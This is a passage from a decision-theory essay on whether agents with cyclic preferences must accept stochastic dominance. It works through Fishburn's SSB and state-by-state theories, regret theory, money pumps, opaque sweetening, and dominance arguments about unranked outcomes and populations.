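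A defender can say that the table measures how good one set of chances is compared with another and isn't meant as a forecast, so it doesn't matter how the tickets connect them. The critic's best answer is that the connection affects what the collector knows. She can know that the dollar will get her a stamp she prefers if there is a single drum, but not if there are separate drums. The connection may not affect anything she cares about having, but her knowledge, as well as the prizes, can give her a reason to choose.

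Her attitude also leads to odd behaviour over time. Suppose the organiser will let her look at the winning ticket for free before she decides whether to pay. If she looks, she will pay, whatever she sees, and so get the shifted draw less a dollar. Deciding without looking lets her keep the original draw and the dollar, so by her own theory she should refuse to look.

She should even pay 50 cents to avoid seeing the ticket. The original draw less 50 cents gives her the same chances of each stamp as the shifted draw less a dollar, and it leaves her with 50 cents more. Yet on ticket 1 she ends up with A less 50 cents, when she would rather have C less a dollar. On the other two tickets, too, she gets the outcome she likes less. She has paid to avoid free information, and she is certain to be less satisfied as a result.

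Looking ahead can protect someone from a money pump, but it doesn't protect her here. She pays to stay ignorant because she has correctly predicted her own behaviour. She could avoid the payment by resolving to look at the ticket and then keep her dollar. But she would then have to turn down a stamp she prefers, at a price she thinks is fair, with no uncertainty left to justify refusing.

### Whether anything is actually better before the draw

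Williamson states the objection using two principles that link what is actually better to what one should choose. If an agent is certain that one of two options is actually better, it seems that she should choose it. Similarly, if she knows that a fully informed friend who shared her preferences would tell her to choose one option over the other, it seems that she should follow the advice without waiting to hear it, and such a friend would tell the collector to pay.

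It can be right to choose an option while knowing that some other option is better. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. One is sure to relieve a patient's symptoms. Of the other two, one would cure him and one would kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she is certain that one of the others is better. But she doesn't know which one. The example is therefore compatible with a narrower principle, that one shouldn't choose an option when one knows of a particular alternative that will turn out better, as the collector does.

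One reply on her behalf is that there may be no fact about which option is better apart from her present view of the options. A doctor who doesn't know which drug cures the patient is missing a fact, but on this reply the collector is not. Only her preferences can make one draw better than the other, and before the draw she prefers to keep the dollar. Afterwards she will take a different view, but she will then be comparing two stamps instead of two sets of chances, and her later view doesn't override her earlier one.

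This reply is strongest if "actually better" refers to something beyond anyone's preferences. It is weaker against the objection stated in terms of advice, which only needs the preferences of an informed friend. Another weakness is that the collector's preferences don't change when she sees her ticket. She already has a preference about each of the three tickets, and the draw only tells her which preference applies. A critic can therefore state the complaint entirely in terms of the preferences she already has.

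Her defender might add that the friend's advice is less reliable than it seems. If the organiser offered the original draw and both possible shifts, a friend who knew that ticket 1 had come up would have to choose among A, C and B. He would have the same cyclic preferences as the collector and no better idea than she does of which to choose. This may weaken his authority when all three draws are available. But the Easy Lottery offers only the original draw and one shift, and he can choose between those without this difficulty.

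The reply is also unavailable to some of the people who most need it. It suits someone like Fred, whose cycle consists of his own preferences about food and money, but Temkin's cycles are about which outcomes are better, whatever anyone prefers. If the shifted draw would produce a better outcome in that sense on each ticket, someone who refuses the shift knows that she is choosing the draw that will turn out worse.

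## Keeping cyclic preferences by comparing acts state by state

The collector would avoid these objections by paying the dollar. To justify paying, she has to keep statewise dominance and reject the relabelling principle. She then holds that one act can be better than another even though both give the same lottery.

### What a choice can change

When ticket 1 comes up in the Easy Lottery, the collector gets A if she kept her dollar and C if she paid. Neither choice gives her B, so she learns nothing about the effects of her decision by comparing A with B on this ticket. On this view, she should consider only the difference her decision makes in each state, and give more weight to more probable states.

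Fishburn's skew-symmetric additive (SSA) theory turns this idea into a formula. It uses the same pair scores φ(x, y) as SSB theory, but only for outcomes that two acts, f and g, give in the same state:

φ(f, g) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × φ(f(s), g(s)).

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in that state. The agent should prefer f if the total is positive and g if it is negative. If she prefers f's outcome in every state, every term is positive, so the theory respects statewise dominance even when her preferences among outcomes are cyclic.

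With the earlier scores for the Easy Lottery, paying gets 0.9 on each ticket and therefore 0.9 overall. SSB theory gave −0.1 because it also counted six pairs of stamps from different tickets.

The two theories agree when the draws are independent. If the collector can draw from the left drum for free or from the right drum for a dollar, a state must specify a ticket from each drum. There are nine equally likely states, one for each pair of tickets, so paying scores −0.1 and she keeps her dollar. In the Easy Lottery itself, she would pay whether or not she looked at the winning ticket, so she has no reason to avoid looking.

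The theory keeps much of the standard account of rational choice. The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about preferences between acts. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives the state-by-state formula from Savage's axioms, but weakens the one that requires preferences to form an ordering and adds a principle of conditional dominance. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* also starts from axioms like Savage's, drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others.

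### The fruit lotteries on a coin

Suppose that, in Carlsmith's example, a coin decides between apples and pears in lottery I, and each step in the cycle scores 1. The same coin can decide the prizes of lottery II in two ways.

| | Heads | Tails | Score for lottery I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery I | apples | pears | |
| Lottery II, oranges on heads | oranges | grapes | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Lottery II, grapes on heads | grapes | oranges | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |

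The agent should choose lottery I if lottery II gives oranges on heads, but should choose lottery II if it gives grapes on heads. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different pairs of acts. Carlsmith asked which lottery she would pick, and on this theory she can't answer until she knows how the two lotteries' prizes are correlated. If each lottery has its own coin, the score is zero, as in SSB theory.

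The two arrangements of lottery II tie when she compares them with each other. One gives her oranges instead of grapes on heads and grapes instead of oranges on tails, and these differences cancel under the sign rule. So the fruit example requires her to give up only transitivity for acts. She has to reject the relabelling principle because of the three-ticket draw.

Her reasoning assumes that the same state would have come about whichever option she chose. This is clearly true if the organiser has already drawn a ticket and put it under a cup. But if he draws after she decides, getting out her purse might delay him by a second, and he might then pick a different ticket. Paying would then be more like switching to another drum, and she should keep her dollar. So whether she should pay depends on when he draws, which is odd, because her chances of getting each stamp are the same in both cases.

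*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle 1987) proposes a model that makes this choice explicit. Each state gives a lottery instead of a final outcome. The model compares the lotteries within each state by the SSB formula and then adds the results across states. The collector pays if the three tickets are states, but not if they are chances within a single state. The formula works either way, so she needs an independent reason to classify the draw as states or as chances.

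### Regret theory

In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a theory that gives a psychological reason for comparing options state by state. On their account, how a person feels about a prize depends partly on what she would have won with the option she turned down.

Suppose c(x) is how much she would like x if she had received it without making a choice, and R is an adjustment for regret or for its opposite, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. Getting x and missing y is then worth

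c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)).

The score φ(x, y) is the value of getting x and missing y minus the value of getting y and missing x. Swapping x and y reverses its sign, so it can serve as a pair score in Fishburn's formula.

A simple case is a gambler who values every dollar equally and never rejoices. If she ends up with d dollars less than the other option would have paid, her regret is as bad as losing d²/10 dollars. Regret over missing out on $1 is as bad as losing 10 cents, but regret over missing out on $20 is as bad as losing $40. She holds a draw with three equally likely tickets, and she may exchange it for one of the other draws in the table.

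| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her draw | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Straight offer | $9 | $19 | $29 |
| Shifted offer | $29 | $9 | $19 |

If she chooses between her draw and the straight offer, she keeps her draw, which pays a dollar more on every ticket. The next table shows what each option is worth to her if the alternative is the shifted offer.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Average |
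|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her draw | 10 − 36.1 = −26.1 | 20 | 30 | 7.97 |
| Take the shifted offer | 29 | 9 − 12.1 = −3.1 | 19 − 12.1 = 6.9 | 10.93 |

She takes the shifted offer because the large regret she might feel on ticket 1 outweighs the smaller regrets on the other tickets. Yet she refuses the other offer, which has the same three prizes with the same chances.

By accepting, she also violates stochastic dominance for money. Her own draw has the same chances as the shifted offer and each prize is a dollar higher, so it dominates under every version of the principle. Her preferences among the prizes contain no cycle, because she always prefers more money to less. Under SSB theory with the same scores, she would keep her draw. Rejecting the relabelling principle can therefore lead to dominance violations in plain choices about money, which SSB theory avoids.

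In return, regret theory explains choices that expected utility theory forbids, but the explanation depends on how the gambles are connected. In Allais's example, the earlier scores made $1 million for certain better than the first gamble, and a 10% chance of $5 million better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But the second comparison treated the gambles as independent. Suppose instead that one draw from 100 tickets decides both, with $5 million on tickets 1 to 10 and $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The $5 million gamble then does better on ten tickets and worse on ticket 11, just as the first gamble does against the certain $1 million. Each gamble falls short by 0.01 overall, so the agent has to make the same choice in both cases, as expected utility theory requires.

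### When regret respects dominance and when it is transitive

The gambler's mistake, if it is one, isn't limited to her particular rate of regret. *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory* (Quiggin 1990) shows that preferences based on regret do not satisfy the usual definition of stochastic dominance, and that violations are in general "not merely permitted but required". Quiggin also characterises the exact dominance rule these preferences do satisfy, which is weaker than stochastic dominance but stronger than statewise dominance.

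The Red and Green tickets are an intermediate case. Red pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while Green pays $1 and $3, so Red's score is (φ($4, $1) + φ($2, $3))/2. More money improves the score, so φ($4, $1) is higher than φ($3, $1), and φ($2, $3) is higher than φ($1, $3). Since φ($3, $1) and φ($1, $3) sum to zero, Red's score is positive. A person who feels regret will therefore prefer Red, although it is not better in every state. The same argument works whenever swapping prizes between pairs of equally likely states is enough to show dominance.

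It can fail when prizes have to move round three states. Put any three amounts x, y and z on three equally likely tickets, in that order, and then move each prize to the next ticket. The shifted draw's score against the original is

(φ(z, x) + φ(x, y) + φ(y, z))/3.

If this is positive, the agent prefers the shifted draw, and if it is negative, she prefers the draw shifted the other way. If small changes in money change the scores only slightly, she will still choose the draw she prefers when it comes with a small enough fee, and so she will accept a dominated gamble.

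She can avoid ever doing so only if her scores make this sum zero for every three amounts. By the sign rule, that means φ(x, y) = φ(x, z) − φ(y, z). If we hold z fixed and call φ(x, z) the utility of x, every score is a difference between two utilities, and she maximises expected utility. So under the additive formula, if regret makes her choices violate expected utility theory, she must sometimes pick a dominated gamble.

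Such an agent also has intransitive preferences among gambles. If she prefers the shifted draw to the original, she also prefers a draw shifted twice to one shifted once, and the original to the one shifted twice. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove a more general result. They measure regret for each pair of amounts with a function that is zero when the amounts are equal, rises with the amount the agent gets and falls with the amount she misses. Comparing two gambles produces a list of these regrets with their probabilities, which the agent may evaluate in any continuous way, not only by averaging. Their theorem is that a complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic preference can be based on regret if and only if it is an expected utility preference.

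The proof begins by showing that such an agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same amounts with the same probabilities, which is the relabelling principle. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found that this step fails as originally stated because it doesn't assume completeness. One of their counterexamples is an agent who judges no gamble to be at least as good as any gamble, including itself. Her preferences are trivially transitive and continuous because she has none, but she is not indifferent between any two gambles.

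In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal restate the step, adding completeness and statewise monotonicity and defining continuity so that two gambles with the same distribution are interchangeable. They acknowledge that this definition assumes the step's conclusion, but report that a weaker one is enough. On the weaker definition, which doesn't assume the relabelling principle, one gamble approaches another only if their payoffs become close in nearly every state. Under these conditions, someone who compares gambles by regret can't reject the principle and keep transitive preferences among acts, though defenders of cyclic preferences may not mind.

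### Paying again for the same chances

After buying one shift in the Easy Lottery, the collector has equally good reason to buy another. The table shows three consecutive offers, with each dollar lowering a stamp's score by 0.1.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Score for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | |
| First payment | C, less $1 | A, less $1 | B, less $1 | 0.9 |
| Second payment | B, less $2 | C, less $2 | A, less $2 | 0.9 |
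| Third payment | A, less $3 | B, less $3 | C, less $3 | 0.9 |

Her final position scores −0.3 compared with her starting position, because she has the same tickets and $3 less. The two-option theory gives her no reason to stop there, and after another three payments she would have lost $6.

The gambler who feels regret is in the same position. She has no cyclic preferences among prizes, so a trader could not exploit her by exchanging one sum of money for another, but he can do so by rearranging the sums across her tickets. Each further shift, after she pays a dollar for it, gains her $19 on one ticket and loses her $11 on each of the others, so she accepts it for the same reason as before. After three payments, her tickets pay $7, $17 and $27 instead of $10, $20 and $30.

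Loomes and Sugden answered this kind of charge in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. They generalise the theory to choices among more than two options and show that a person with intransitive pairwise preferences need not be caught in an endless cycle or "money-pumped" into bankruptcy. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* similarly extends its axioms by letting preferences between two acts depend on what else is available.

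This could help the collector. If all three arrangements are available from the start, each is better than one of the others on every ticket and worse than the remaining one on every ticket. Their scores are therefore equal, and she has no reason to pay for any of them. Someone who foresees the later offers can reason the same way.

This protects her from the series of payments but not from the first one. It also makes her choice depend on options she won't take, since she pays when only one shift is available but keeps her dollar when the organiser adds the other.

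### Whether she ends up better off

Williamson asks why anyone should care about being rational if this is what rationality requires. Most people want to choose rationally because they expect it to serve them well. The collector has paid for a draw with the same stamps and the same chances, and it is hard to see what she has gained.

Fishburn argues that the person who pays the dollar ends up better off, since on every ticket she thinks the improvement is worth more than a dollar. Someone who keeps the dollar can say only that her chances were just as good, and by then she has a stamp she would have paid to exchange.

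This is a good answer for a single payment but a less convincing one for three. Each payment leaves her better off than refusing it would have, but together they leave her with the same stamp and $3 less. Her own principle, statewise dominance, supports each payment, but if she had to choose at the start between making all three and making none, it would require her to make none.

The draw gives the collector a new way to lose. Fishburn could reply that this is only the original cycle again. The ordinary money pump works on her without any tickets, and anyone who thinks her preferences are rational has already accepted that a series of improvements can end in a loss. However, a collector who judged lotteries by their probabilities would be open to the trader's exchanges of stamps but would never buy a shift.

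### Regret as part of the outcome

Another reply to regret theory is that regret belongs in the description of the outcome. The gambler minds having $10 when she could have had $29, so for her that is a different outcome from having $10 after missing only $9. If outcomes include what she missed, the straight offer and the shifted offer don't contain the same prizes, so her choices don't violate the relabelling principle.

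To compare her draw with the shifted offer, she gave a value to each combination of money and regret and took the average, as expected utility theory recommends. Her choice violates dominance for money because she also cares about regret and, like any ordinary agent with such a preference, is willing to spend money to avoid it.

This makes the gambler easier to defend but doesn't support rejecting the relabelling principle. It also doesn't help someone whose state-by-state comparisons have nothing to do with regret. In salience theory (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer 2012), for example, some differences between options in the same state stand out and so influence the choice more. Herweg and Müller (2019) prove that salience theory is mathematically a special case of regret theory, although its psychological basis is different. But the fact that a difference stands out is a poor reason to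 pay for it.

If the collector feels no regret, she can't justify paying her dollar by saying it spares her regret. She has to say that getting C instead of A matters in itself, even if she never thinks about the A she missed. If she does appeal to regret, she has to describe each stamp by what she missed, which removes the cycle she set out to defend.

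## What else in decision theory relies on the principle

A defender of cyclic preferences who rejects half of stochastic dominance also loses a premise used in other arguments. Decision theorists who disagree about risk treat the principle as common ground, and philosophers have used it in disputes about unranked outcomes, the value of populations and how much rationality requires of a gambler. How much she loses depends on how widely she has to reject the principle.

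### Theories of choice that respect the principle

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) point out in *Share the Sugar* that stochastic dominance is compatible with a wide range of attitudes to risk. Expected utility theory satisfies it, and so does risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows more caution.

Let a, b and c be the utility gained in going from $1 to $2, $2 to $3 and $3 to $4. The Red ticket's expected utility was a + b/2 + c/2, and the Green ticket's was a/2 + b/2. Risk-weighted theory keeps these gains but replaces each chance of reaching a threshold with a weight, which rises from 0 to 1 as the chance does. A cautious person might give a 50% chance a weight of only 1/4, which makes Red worth a + b/4 + c/4 and Green a/4 + b/4. Red is still worth more, because a higher chance of reaching a threshold never gets a lower weight.

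Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually choose, weights chances in much the same way. It applies one weighting to the chance of winning at least a given amount and another to the chance of losing at least a given amount. A dominating lottery gives at least as high a chance of the first and no higher a chance of the second, so this theory also respects the principle.

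Weighting each prize's probability on its own can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but treats each 1% chance as if it were 2%. She can have $10 for certain or draw one of 100 tickets, which pay $9.00, $9.01 and so on up to $9.99. The prizes add up to $949.50, so she values the draw at 0.02 × $949.50, or $18.99. She therefore chooses the draw over the certain $10, even though every ticket pays less than $10.

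This person looks only at probabilities and prizes, so she respects the relabelling principle, but she violates statewise dominance. The gambler who feels regret respects statewise dominance but violates the relabelling principle when she exchanges her draw for one with the same chances of slightly smaller prizes. Someone who rejected both principles could prefer Blue to Red, even though Red pays a dollar more however the coin lands.

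Few defenders of cyclic preferences want to make such choices. SSB theory can avoid them with suitable scores, so one can reject stochastic dominance for stamps and still accept it for dollars. But the principle is also used in arguments about prizes that are neither money nor part of a cycle.

### Gambles on unranked prizes

Suppose someone does not rank a career in law against a career in poetry, and an extra dollar would not change that. A fair coin toss decided which job offer went into which of two sealed envelopes, and one envelope also contains a dollar.

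| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain envelope | law | poetry |
| Sweetened envelope | poetry, plus $1 | law, plus $1 |

Caspar Hare made cases like this well known in 2010. Philosophers call them opaque sweetening because the person choosing can't see which prize the sweetener comes with. This version adapts one by Francis and Gustafsson.

Both envelopes give her an even chance of each career, and the sweetened one also gives her a dollar, so stochastic dominance requires her to prefer it. But she is choosing either between poetry with a dollar and law, if the coin landed heads, or between law with a dollar and poetry, if it landed tails, and she has no preference in either case. She can therefore be certain that she does not prefer what is in the sweetened envelope to what is in the plain one.

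She may therefore lack a preference between the envelopes, according to a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality. The principle permits someone not to prefer one act to another if, in every state, she may rationally fail to prefer the first act's outcome to the second's. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a version of it, as have Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Hare, Ralf Bader, and Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance.

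One argument for Statewise Maximality appeals to advice. However the coin landed, a friend who had seen it and shared the chooser's preferences would not prefer the sweetened envelope, so it seems that the chooser may lack that preference too. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't adopt every attitude we expect an informed friend to have. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet is like the doctor with three drugs. She knows that an informed friend would rank one of the bets above not betting, but she doesn't know which one.

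They do accept deference when she knows that the friend would prefer one particular gamble to another. The collector in the Easy Lottery knows this, so their limit on deference does not justify her keeping the dollar.

Schoenfield appeals to the purpose of rules for gambling, which is presumably to help people get outcomes they prefer. If nothing in the sweetened envelope is preferable to what is in the plain one, this purpose doesn't justify a rule that requires people to choose the sweetened envelope.

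Francis and Gustafsson consider several ways to make this idea precise. One is to choose whichever gamble is more likely to give a preferred outcome, but they dismiss it because a bet with a 40% chance of a large prize can be worth taking. Another is to add up how much better or worse an act does in each state, counting a state as neutral if the agent has no preference between its outcomes. This rule favors an act that does better in one state and is unranked in the others. The three draws below illustrate its consequences.

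| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | law, plus $1 | poetry | law |
| Second draw | law | law, plus $1 | poetry |
| Third draw | poetry | law | law, plus $1 |

The first draw beats the second on ticket 1, the second beats the third on ticket 2, and the third beats the first on ticket 3. All the other comparisons are between unranked outcomes, so her preferences among the draws have to be cyclic. Francis and Gustafsson reject this way of counting because they hold, based on money-pump arguments, that cyclic preferences are irrational.

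A defender of cyclic preferences can't use that objection. But if she judges lotteries by probabilities alone, she can still object that the three draws give the same chances of the same careers. If she compares acts state by state, she already accepts cycles among draws like these.

Francis and Gustafsson propose looking instead at her reasons for liking each career. Suppose law pays $60,000 a year more and poetry is more fulfilling. On heads, the plain envelope pays $59,999 more, but the sweetened one gives her the more fulfilling career. On tails, the sweetened envelope pays $60,001 more, but the plain one gives her the more fulfilling career. The two differences in fulfilment are equal and cancel out, while the sweetened envelope has the larger advantage in money. She therefore has no reason of either kind to want the plain one, even though she never prefers the sweetened envelope's outcome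 overall.

This is the most useful of their arguments for a defender of cycles, because it doesn't assume transitivity. It works even for someone who compares acts state by state, as long as she can compare differences in pay across states, and likewise differences in fulfilment. It has less bearing on prizes that don't divide neatly into separate advantages.

Their positive argument for stochastic dominance is more general but needs stronger assumptions. It relies on coin-flip indifference. Someone is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if she doesn't care which one comes on heads and which on tails. If she is coin-flip indifferent between law and poetry, the plain envelope is as good as one that gives poetry on heads and law on tails. The sweetened envelope is better than that one by a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain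 one.

To show that she should be coin-flip indifferent between unranked prizes, they introduce a third prize that is worse than both in every respect, such as a job that is both badly paid and dull. Nobody doubts that she should be coin-flip indifferent between law and this job, or between poetry and this job, because she can rank the two jobs in each pair.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
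| Start | law | poetry | dull job |
| After one swap | dull job | poetry | law |
| After two swaps | poetry | dull job | law |
| After three swaps | poetry | law | dull job |

Each swap exchanges the dull job with one of the careers and leaves the third ticket unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore a ticket whose prize stays the same, so each swap makes no difference to her. By transitivity, the last row is then exactly as good as the first. These two rows differ only in that law and poetry have traded places on tickets 1 and 2, so she is coin-flip indifferent between the careers.

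The last step requires indifference between acts to be transitive, which the defender of cycles has good reason to deny. Francis and Gustafsson also warn that, under their assumptions, failures of coin-flip indifference are "infectious". If coin-flip indifference holds between X and Y but fails between X and Z, it must also fail between Y and Z.

### The dominance argument against incomplete preferences

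If unranked outcomes cause this much trouble, one might conclude that there aren't any. Tarsney and colleagues argue for that conclusion about the value of lives and populations. In their example, Patricia could be an artist or a banker, and neither life is better for her. Paul has the same options, and a single coin toss decides which career each of them has.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1: Patricia | artist | banker |
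| Lottery 1: Paul | banker | artist |
| Lottery 2: Patricia | artist, plus $1,000 | banker |
| Lottery 2: Paul | artist | banker |

Lottery 2 seems better. Both lotteries give Paul and Patricia an even chance of each life, and Lottery 2 adds $1,000 to one of Patricia's two possible outcomes. But Lottery 2 will produce either two artists or two bankers, while Lottery 1 will produce one of each. If the two lives are unranked, two artists and two bankers are both unranked against one of each, and $1,000 is too little to change that. No possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any possible outcome of Lottery 1, so it seems that Lottery 2 can't be better.

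The formal argument has five premises.

| Premise | Content | Uses stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Negative dominance | One lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. | No |
| Personal Good | If everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, a lottery that gives someone a better prospect, and everyone else a prospect at least as good, is better overall. Stochastic dominance settles which prospects are better. | Yes |
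| Incomparability Transmission | If two outcomes differ only in which of two unranked lives one person has, the outcomes are unranked. | No |
| Small Improvements | If an outcome is unranked against two others, some slight change for one person makes it better or worse but leaves it unranked against both. | No |
| Richness | The outcomes and lotteries in the argument are among those that can be ranked. | No |

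Only Personal Good depends on stochastic dominance, and it relies on a different part of the principle for each person. For Patricia, Lottery 2 is better on heads and the same on tails, so statewise dominance is enough. For Paul, the two lotteries swap which life he gets on heads and which on tails, so we need the relabelling principle to conclude that they are equally good for him. Someone who rejects that principle can say that the lotteries are unranked for Paul, because the lives they give him are unranked whichever way the coin lands. Personal Good then has no support in this case, and the argument fails.

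Someone who rejects statewise dominance instead has a weaker reply. She no longer has a general rule implying that Patricia's prospect is better, but she would still need some special reason to deny that an even chance of a $1,000 bonus improves it.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a later version of the paper by Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, keeps negative dominance and the principle about individual prospects as its two central premises. The earlier version applies the same method to views on which a life can be unranked against never existing, and to cases with whole groups of people in place of Patricia and Paul.

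It also proves a result that depends more heavily on stochastic dominance: if all outcomes are ranked, then so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. The proof replaces each possible population with an equally good one made up of different people, and then moves all these people into a single state. Everyone's own chances stay the same, so by Personal Good the lottery is as good as before. Two lotteries can then be compared by comparing two very large populations. The proof uses stochastic dominance as a separate premise and transitivity to join the steps, so anyone who accepts Temkin's cycles among populations can reject the proof by denying either one.

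Someone who rejects stochastic dominance can still accept negative dominance. Lederman introduced negative dominance with the thought that a person never takes home a lottery, only one of its outcomes. He proves that it is consistent with the matching version of stochastic dominance, and Tarsney and colleagues note that neither principle implies the other. Both of Fishburn's theories satisfy negative dominance. If no outcome of one lottery is preferred to any outcome of another, none of the scores in the first lottery's favour is positive, so their average isn't positive and the first lottery isn't preferred.

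The principle is more controversial when outcomes are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job offer with a choice of two contracts. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts should presumably prefer the first contract, because it offers more of both than the toss does on average. But she may not prefer it to either result of the toss, in which case her preference violates negative dominance.

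Lederman shows that negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom, not just with the use of averages. Suppose someone likes apples and oranges but leaves some trades between them unranked. When a gamble involves only one kind of fruit, she values it at its average. Each row below is a result with probability 1/4.

| At the start | After the improvement |
|---|---|
| two more apples | two more apples |
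| two fewer oranges | two more apples, two fewer oranges |
| two more oranges | two more oranges |
| two fewer apples | two more oranges, two fewer apples |

In the left-hand column, the gains and losses of apples average out, and so do those of oranges. By independence, the whole lottery is as good as no change. The right-hand column is the same except that two of its results come with extra fruit, so it is better than no change.

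In the first two results on the right, taken together, she gains two apples and has an even chance of losing two oranges. For her, this is as good as gaining two apples and losing one orange. Similarly, the last two together are as good as gaining two oranges and losing one apple. By independence again, an even chance of these two trades is better than no change. But if she ranks neither trade against no change, negative dominance implies that an even chance of them is not better.

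Anyone who accepts expected utility reasoning for unranked outcomes therefore has to give up negative dominance. A defender of cycles who follows SSB theory has already rejected independence, so this result gives her no reason to give up negative dominance. The dominance argument can still be a problem for her if she also leaves some lives unranked, but whether its most disputed premise is true doesn't depend on her views on cycles.

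### Stochastic dominance as a complete theory

Christian Tarsney has separately proposed a theory in which an agent may choose any option unless an available alternative stochastically dominates it. On this theory, rationality requires nothing else of choices under risk.

This seems far too permissive. It would apparently let someone choose a certain $1 over an even chance of $3, or over a 99% chance of $1 million. Tarsney answers that people never face such choices in isolation. The final outcome also depends on everything else that might affect what they care about, and this background uncertainty can make a favourable gamble stochastically dominant.

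Suppose an agent cares about her total wealth and can take either $1 for certain or an even chance of $3 or nothing. The rest of her wealth is uncertain and independent of her choice. It lies some whole number of dollars above or below a central figure, with no upper or lower limit, and each amount is 10% less likely than the amount one dollar closer to the centre.

For any target for her total wealth, the certain dollar gives her an advantage only if the rest of her wealth is exactly $1 short and the gamble would have lost. The gamble gives her an advantage if she is $2 or $3 short and it wins. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble makes her more likely to reach the target if being $2 or $3 short is more likely than being $1 short. This is true for every target because neighbouring amounts are so close in probability. Even far below the centre of the distribution, being $2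 short is 90% as likely as being $1 short, and being $3 short is 81% as likely.

The gamble therefore dominates the certain dollar once the background is included, although neither option dominates the other without it. The theory then requires her to take the gamble, as expected value reasoning would.

The principle doesn't require her to accept every gamble with a higher average. Suppose she can exchange the certain dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of $2 million. For a target far below the centre, she is only nine times as likely to be more than $1 short as to be exactly $1 short, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on add up to 9. The certain dollar always makes up a $1 shortfall. The gamble can also make up larger ones, but it pays out only one time in a million. It therefore makes her less likely to reach low targets, so she may refuse it.

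This combination of results is attractive because expected value reasoning has an awkward implication, that people should chase tiny chances of huge prizes. But Tarsney's theory has no other principle to guide choices if stochastic dominance fails. An agent with other principles can stop using stochastic dominance in some cases and still have guidance in those cases. Under Tarsney's theory, she may choose any option when none dominates another.

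### Restricting the principle to outcomes without a cycle

A defender of cyclic preferences can reply by applying the matching version of stochastic dominance only when the possible outcomes of the two lotteries contain no weak cycle. By the theorem about weak cycles, the principle so restricted never contradicts itself. Red still beats Green, and nobody can use the shifted draw of three stamps against her.

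The collector's restriction must depend only on her preferences among the outcomes of the two lotteries she is comparing. Suppose she finds stamp A exactly as good as $30 and stamp C exactly as good as $20, but prefers C to A. Then C is better than A, A is as good as $30, $30 is better than $20, and $20 is as good as C. This weak cycle includes both $20 and $30, so if the restriction excluded every outcome that belongs to some cycle, she could no longer use stochastic dominance to compare lotteries over those two sums.

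On that reading, the dispute over opaque sweetening is almost unchanged. Law with a dollar is better than law, and poetry with a dollar is better than poetry, but the two careers are unranked, so there is no weak cycle. She still has to prefer the sweetened envelope. The dominance argument against incomplete preferences also still works, at least for Patricia and Paul, because their possible lives contain no weak cycle either. She can't use the further result about ranking all lotteries, because it requires transitivity.

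Tarsney's theory fares much worse, because it depends on background uncertainty. If the collector has even a tiny chance of inheriting each of the three stamps whatever she does, the possible outcomes of every option include a cycle. The restricted principle then no longer applies to any of her choices, and the theory permits her to turn down a free dollar.

The same difficulty affects the restriction outside Tarsney's theory. Two lotteries might be identical except that one gives a 60% chance of $100 and the other a 50% chance. If both also include a one-in-a-billion chance of each stamp, the restricted principle no longer favours the lottery with the 60% chance. Real choices involve small chances of almost everything, so the restricted principle would hardly ever apply.

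The restricted principle is also too strong. Suppose the three tickets in a draw carry A, B and nothing. The collector prefers A to B and either stamp to nothing, so these prizes contain no cycle, and the principle therefore implies that moving the prizes to other tickets makes no difference. Suppose also that she compares acts state by state, that each step in the cycle scores 1, and that each stamp scores 5 against nothing.

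| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draw | A | B | nothing |
| Shifted draw | nothing | A | B |
| Score for the shifted draw | −5 | 1 | 5 |

The scores add up to 1, so she prefers the shifted draw and would pay a small fee for it. Changing the stamps' scores against nothing can't solve the problem. Suppose we add the total for this draw to the totals for the corresponding draws with B, C and nothing and with C, A and nothing. Each stamp's score against nothing appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. The scores for the three preferences in the cycle remain and add up to 3, so at least one of the draws must have a positive total.

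So someone who follows Fishburn's state-by-state formula can't reject the relabelling principle only for draws that contain the whole cycle. If she can imagine a blank ticket, she also has to reject it for some draws over prizes she ranks in perfect order. Francis and Gustafsson warned about this kind of spread, though here it arises from the additive formula and not from transitivity.

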